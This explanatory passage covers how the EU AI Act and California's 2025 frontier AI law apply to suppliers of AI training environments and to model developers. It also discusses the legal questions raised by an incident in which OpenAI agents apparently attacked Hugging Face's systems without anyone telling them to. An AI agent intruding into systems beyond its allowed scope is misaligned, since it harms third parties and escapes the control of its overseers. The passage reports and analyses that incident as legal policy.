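Under Article 25(4) of the EU AI Act, a company that supplies tools or components for a high-risk AI system must have a written agreement with the system's provider on the information and technical help it will give. The Act's recitals mention training, testing and evaluation among the purposes of such tools. The requirement could therefore cover a commercial environment used to train software that selects job applicants. The same article exempts tools, other than general-purpose models, that are available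 to the public under a free and open-source licence. A supplier that restricts access to an environment, or forbids certain uses, could lose this exemption. This gives suppliers a slight incentive to release their tools fully, even where safety might be a reason for restriction.

The Act also covers environments indirectly, through duties on model developers. They must document how they trained and tested a general-purpose model. If the model poses a systemic risk, they must also evaluate it, protect it against attack and report serious incidents. But the Act generally excludes research and testing before a model reaches the market, so it might not cover an internal model like the one that led the attack on Hugging Face. California's 2025 law on frontier AI also puts its duties on developers of very large models, not on publishers of environments.

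General laws against hacking still apply, but they were written with human intruders in mind. Schneier asked why prosecutors were not charging OpenAI under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The main offences under that Act require a person to have acted knowingly or intentionally, which is hard to prove when nobody told the agents to attack. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible. Its chief executive later said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.
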